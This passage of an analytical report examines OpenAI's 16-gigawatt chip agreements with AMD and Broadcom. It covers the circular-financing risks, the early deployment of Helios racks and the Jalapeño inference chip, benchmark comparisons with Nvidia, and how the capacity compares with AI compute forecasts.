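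Critics compare such deals with the telecommunications boom that ended around 2000. Lucent and Nortel, two large makers of telephone equipment, lent billions of dollars to young network companies, which used the money to buy the lenders' equipment. The loans made demand look stronger than it was. When many of these customers went bankrupt, the suppliers lost the loans as well as the sales.

The comparison fits Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic better than AMD's warrant. Broadcom, like Lucent, can lose money on equipment it has already sold if the customer stops paying. AMD has lent OpenAI nothing under the warrant, and if OpenAI went bankrupt, it would earn no more shares. But AMD could still be hurt, as the telecom suppliers were, if it based factory orders and spending plans on purchases that never came.

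The Bank of England is more concerned with the financial system than with any single supplier. In November 2026 it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made stress in one area more likely to spread, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The deals described here are evidence of that opacity. AMD has withheld the warrant's vesting schedule, and the June announcement of Anthropic's financing did not explain Broadcom's role. Reporting such as Campbell and Pau's *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips* made the guarantee public.

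Defenders reply that customers want these chips anyway, especially from a second GPU supplier. Huang has said that the industry can supply only about 70% of what customers want, according to 鲍 and 张. He sells chips, so he has an interest in saying this, but OpenAI's willingness to sign with so many suppliers at once also points to a real shortage. If the shortage lasts, AMD could sell other customers any GPUs that OpenAI did not take. Lucent could not do this in 2001, when demand collapsed across its industry.

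By December 2026, The Information had reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, signs that the shortage was easing. A glut would weaken AMD's fallback and hurt lenders who count on selling the chips if a customer defaults.

A chip shortage shows that OpenAI wants more computing power, but not that it can pay for it. The money from outside the circular financing is what customers pay to use OpenAI's products. If that reaches $105 billion in 2027, OpenAI can pay rent on the first gigawatts largely from sales, and the suppliers' support will matter much less. If it falls far short, OpenAI will need more help from its suppliers, probably while their own share prices are falling.

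## What has been deployed, and how 16 gigawatts compares with compute forecasts

By early December 2026, nearly all of the 16 GW had yet to be deployed. OpenAI was running its first racks of AMD GPUs, but AMD had not delivered the first full gigawatt. OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, worked in the laboratory but was not due to reach volume production until 2027.

### AMD's first racks

The first GPU AMD is shipping under the agreement is the MI455X. AMD sells it as part of Helios, a liquid-cooled rack that holds 72 GPUs, 18 CPUs and the networking between them (AMD, 2026).

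On 3 November 2026 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already brought their first Helios racks online. In July OpenAI had expected to reach this point in the fourth quarter, so it was on time or slightly early. AMD's original timetable, which called only for a start in the second half of 2026, was also met.

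The Next Web's *AMD’s Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* gave a slower schedule, with engineering samples in late 2026 and mass production in the second quarter of 2027. Su's more recent account contradicts the date for samples, but the date for mass production may still be roughly right, because AMD has not said how many racks it has shipped. In the Chinese transcript of the call in Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), Su said that production of Helios and the MI450 series was still at an early stage and that deployments would rise sharply in the fourth quarter.

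AMD's revenue confirms that the first gigawatt is not complete. Its data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter, including sales of server processors. By the lowest estimate, a gigawatt of AMD's GPUs costs about $10 billion, so AMD could not have delivered a full gigawatt that quarter even if OpenAI had been its only customer.

The fourth quarter will probably not be enough either. AMD forecast total revenue of about $17 billion and expected AI chips to bring in more than server processors. If its other businesses stay near $5 billion, the data-centre business will bring in about $12 billion, with perhaps $6–8 billion of that from AI chips sold to all customers, including OpenAI.

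AMD's customers plan to deploy about 3 GW of its hardware in 2027, according to Kovar. Su said AMD had worked with them on land and power and knew which data centres the GPUs would go to. AMD is less sure of its own supply, and Eastmoney reported that demand exceeded what AMD could make, mainly because memory, wafers and chip packaging were limited.

OpenAI will also have strong competition for those 3 GW. Anthropic has agreed to deploy up to 2 GW of AMD's GPUs, and the first gigawatt is due to ship in the first half of 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*). If that gigawatt counts towards the 3 GW, 2 GW is left for OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and other customers. OpenAI could still receive the rest of its first gigawatt in 2027, but it would need about half of that 2 GW.

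Part of it should come from the 457 megawatts (MW) that TensorWave is to supply. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*, reported that TensorWave would install Helios racks reserved for OpenAI at several American sites. The company expects to switch on the first in the first half of 2027 and the last by early 2028.

TensorWave has 35 MW installed today, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), so this requires it to grow about thirteenfold in little more than a year. TensorWave says it has secured more than 2 GW of long-term data-centre capacity, so space should be less of a problem than getting the racks, power and cooling ready on time.

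The companies have not said whether the 457 MW counts towards OpenAI's 6 GW. It probably does, since the contract falls under the AMD partnership and AMD's warrant counts purchases by approved third parties. Even if it does, OpenAI needs another 543 MW to complete the first gigawatt.

### How Jalapeño works

A language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. In this second phase, memory speed usually matters more than calculation speed.

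OpenAI designed Jalapeño to move data as little and as quickly as possible. The chip has 216 gigabytes of HBM4, the latest type of high-speed memory, and can read 15.4 terabytes from it per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. OpenAI divided the chip into 64 slices and gave each its own portion of the memory, so that most data stays close to the circuits that use it.

Companies that run models on GPUs often assign the two phases to separate groups of chips. This works well while the mix of long prompts and long answers stays the same, but when it changes, one group sits idle while requests queue for the other. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explain in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI avoids this by running both phases on the same Jalapeño chips, which gives up a little theoretical efficiency.

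Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that Jalapeño is not meant for training new models, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that. The chip's specifications reflect this, with 13.4 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers but only 3.4 quadrillion on the more precise 8-bit numbers. Inference can often use 4-bit numbers without much loss of quality, but training usually needs more precision.

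OpenAI said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Shan and colleagues give about 16 months, counting from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures are compatible if OpenAI's leaves out the early work of building a team and choosing an approach. Either is fast for a first chip. OpenAI's announcement also described the nine months as "from design to production", which is misleading because volume production starts more than a year after tape-out.

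### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI presented its first measurements of Jalapeño in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design. It ran three openly available models on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, and compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The table shows the results from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

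| Model | Nvidia system | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt, Jalapeño against Nvidia | Shortest time to complete a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 against 44,960 (1.9 times) | 1.03 against 1.80 seconds |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 against 11,781 (1.7 times) | 1.65 against 5.99 seconds |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 against 11,862 (1.5 times) | 1.56 against 5.31 seconds |

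Jalapeño leads in efficiency and response time. It is rated at 700 watts, half the GB300's rating. A single GB300 handled about 20% more tokens than a Jalapeño on DeepSeek R1 and 30% more on Kimi K2.5, based on multiplying the figures in the table by the chips' power ratings. Tokens per kilowatt matter more to OpenAI than tokens per chip, because it has more trouble finding electricity than room for chips.

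OpenAI divided by the chips' rated power alone, which excludes the host processors and networking. Jalapeño needs a lot of both, so a complete system draws about 1,250 watts for each 700-watt chip. But Shan and colleagues, who watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, counted all the power a site draws from the grid and still found Jalapeño ahead of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

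Their main reservation is that Jalapeño will compete with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, which was reaching customers by August. They compared Jalapeño with the Rubin results that Nvidia and CoreWeave published in July. Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt and about as many per dollar. It has room to improve because its results, unlike Rubin's, did not use speculative decoding, a method in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check.

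The test requests were also easier than much of OpenAI's real work. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, with long histories that the system must store and retrieve. Shan and colleagues had seen no results for Jalapeño on their benchmark for such work. OpenAI says the chip's lead is larger on OpenAI's most advanced models, but has published no figures for them.

### Whether OpenAI is using Jalapeño yet

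In August OpenAI was planning to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, and it told Axios to expect only a limited number of systems before 2027. By early December it had not publicly confirmed that deployment had begun. A few racks in December would be enough to meet the plan.

Deploying the chips in large numbers will take longer. The Decoder had expected large-scale deployment in late 2026, with Microsoft buying 40% of the chips, but TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reported that volume production would not pick up until 2027. Shan and colleagues write that production will rise gradually through 2027, with most of the chips coming at the end of the year. OpenAI and its data-centre partners are testing reliability until January, and the next goal is 100 MW, 1% of the Broadcom agreement.

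This schedule seems to leave Broadcom little margin to meet its commitment of 1.3 GW for 2027. If most of the chips leave the factory late in the year, OpenAI may not have all of them running until 2028. An improved version of the chip, which was already at the factory in August, should deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the one OpenAI tested first.

### How many chips there are in a gigawatt

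The published figures allow a rough conversion from power to computing speed. According to the hardware site ServeTheHome, a Helios rack needs cooling for up to 245 kilowatts of heat. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the rack's maximum power draw is about the same. A Jalapeño system has two racks, one for the AI chips and one for the host processors, and draws about 160 kilowatts. AMD gives the computing speed of a Helios rack, and a Jalapeño system is 128 times as fast as one of its chips.

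| | AMD Helios | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Power per system | 245 kW | 160 kW |
| Systems per gigawatt | 1,000,000 ÷ 245 = about 4,080 | 1,000,000 ÷ 160 = 6,250 |
| AI chips per system | 72 | 128 |
| AI chips per gigawatt | about 294,000 | 800,000 |
| The same, if the site uses 1.3 watts for each watt that reaches the racks | about 226,000 | about 615,000 |
| 4-bit operations per second per system | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
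| 4-bit operations per second per watt | about 12 trillion | about 11 trillion |

A gigawatt of Jalapeño has almost three times as many AI chips as a gigawatt of Helios but slightly less peak computing power. Any advantage Jalapeño has in use must therefore come from keeping its circuits busier. With 8-bit numbers, Helios can do about twice as many operations per watt, which makes it the better choice for training.

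At this rate, 6 GW of Helios racks would contain 1.4–1.8 million GPUs, well above the hundreds of thousands that RTÉ reported in 2025. AMD plans new generations of GPUs for 2027 and 2028, and the total will be lower if each of those GPUs draws more power.

AMD will also earn money from OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom. Each Jalapeño system has 32 AMD server processors as hosts, or 200,000 per gigawatt.

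### How much computing power 16 GW would add

The growth in OpenAI's computing power depends on how much more electricity its chips use and how much more they do with it:

growth in computing power = growth in electrical power × growth in operations per watt

OpenAI expected to have about 2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Adding 16 GW would bring the total to 18 GW, nine times as much. The calculation below assumes that OpenAI receives all 16 GW by the end of 2029, which is Broadcom's announced end date. AMD has not announced one. The calculation also assumes that the original 2 GW stays in use, and it excludes any capacity OpenAI adds through Nvidia, Amazon and other suppliers.

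The growth in operations per watt is harder to estimate. Jalapeño's measured lead of 1.5–1.9 times over Nvidia's 2025 systems and the improved version's 25% gain suggest that the new chips will perform about twice as many operations per watt as the old ones. Later generations might double that again. The middle column is an average over all 18 GW, including the old chips.

| Work per watt of the new chips, compared with the old | Growth in electrical power | Growth in average work per watt | Growth in computing power, 2025–2029 | Growth per year |
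|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 9 times | none | 9 times | 1.7 times |
| Twice as much | 9 times | 1.9 times | 17 times | 2.0 times |
| Four times as much | 9 times | 3.7 times | 33 times | 2.4 times |

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 39-fold in four years, more than in any row of the table. If deliveries ran to the end of 2030, OpenAI's growth would drop to 1.6–2.0 times a year.

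16 GW would not be enough for OpenAI to keep its share of the world's AI computing power if the market kept growing at its 2026 rate. OpenAI would need about 38 GW of new chips by the end of 2029, assuming those chips do twice as much computing per watt.

The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI measures new sales and the table measures everything OpenAI has installed, though the two growth rates converge over several years of steady growth. Market growth may also slow further. Epoch AI put it at roughly sixfold in 2023, and the rate has since fallen by more than half.

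### Why 16 GW is not one training run

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, forecasts that the largest training run will draw 4–16 GW by 2030. OpenAI's two agreements total 16 GW, but they will not supply a training run of that size, mainly because most of the hardware is for inference. If OpenAI's later chips resemble Jalapeño, only AMD's 6 GW will be suitable for training, and OpenAI will use part of that to serve customers.

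The hardware will also arrive over several years. By the time the last gigawatt is running, the first Helios racks will be about three years old and several generations behind. A company can train one model on a mixture of old and new chips, but the old ones tend to slow down the new ones.

The capacity will also be spread across many places. In training, all the chips work on the same model and must keep exchanging results, which is difficult over long distances. An earlier Epoch AI report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), estimated that a single site could provide 1–5 GW for a training run by 2030. Inference is much easier to spread out, because each copy of a model can answer requests independently. OpenAI links Jalapeño chips in groups of up to 2,048. A full group draws about 2.6 MW, so a gigawatt would power about 390 of them, and they could be at dozens of sites without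 slowing each other down.

Inference chips can still help with training indirectly. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers. Jalapeño could generate those attempts while other chips update the model.

More computing power would not necessarily improve OpenAI's models in proportion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains in capability. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available.

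A gigawatt of Helios racks could do that much work in about 12 hours, using 8-bit numbers and assuming the GPUs achieve 40% of their peak speed. If OpenAI's training runs are of similar size, it needs far less than 16 GW to train a leading model. However, it may train on a larger scale than Anthropic, and it needs far more computing power to serve its users.

Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by trying many ideas, most of which fail, and each trial takes time on the chips. AMD's GPUs could run these trials in addition to training and inference, which makes the AMD agreement more flexible than the Broadcom one, though it is smaller.
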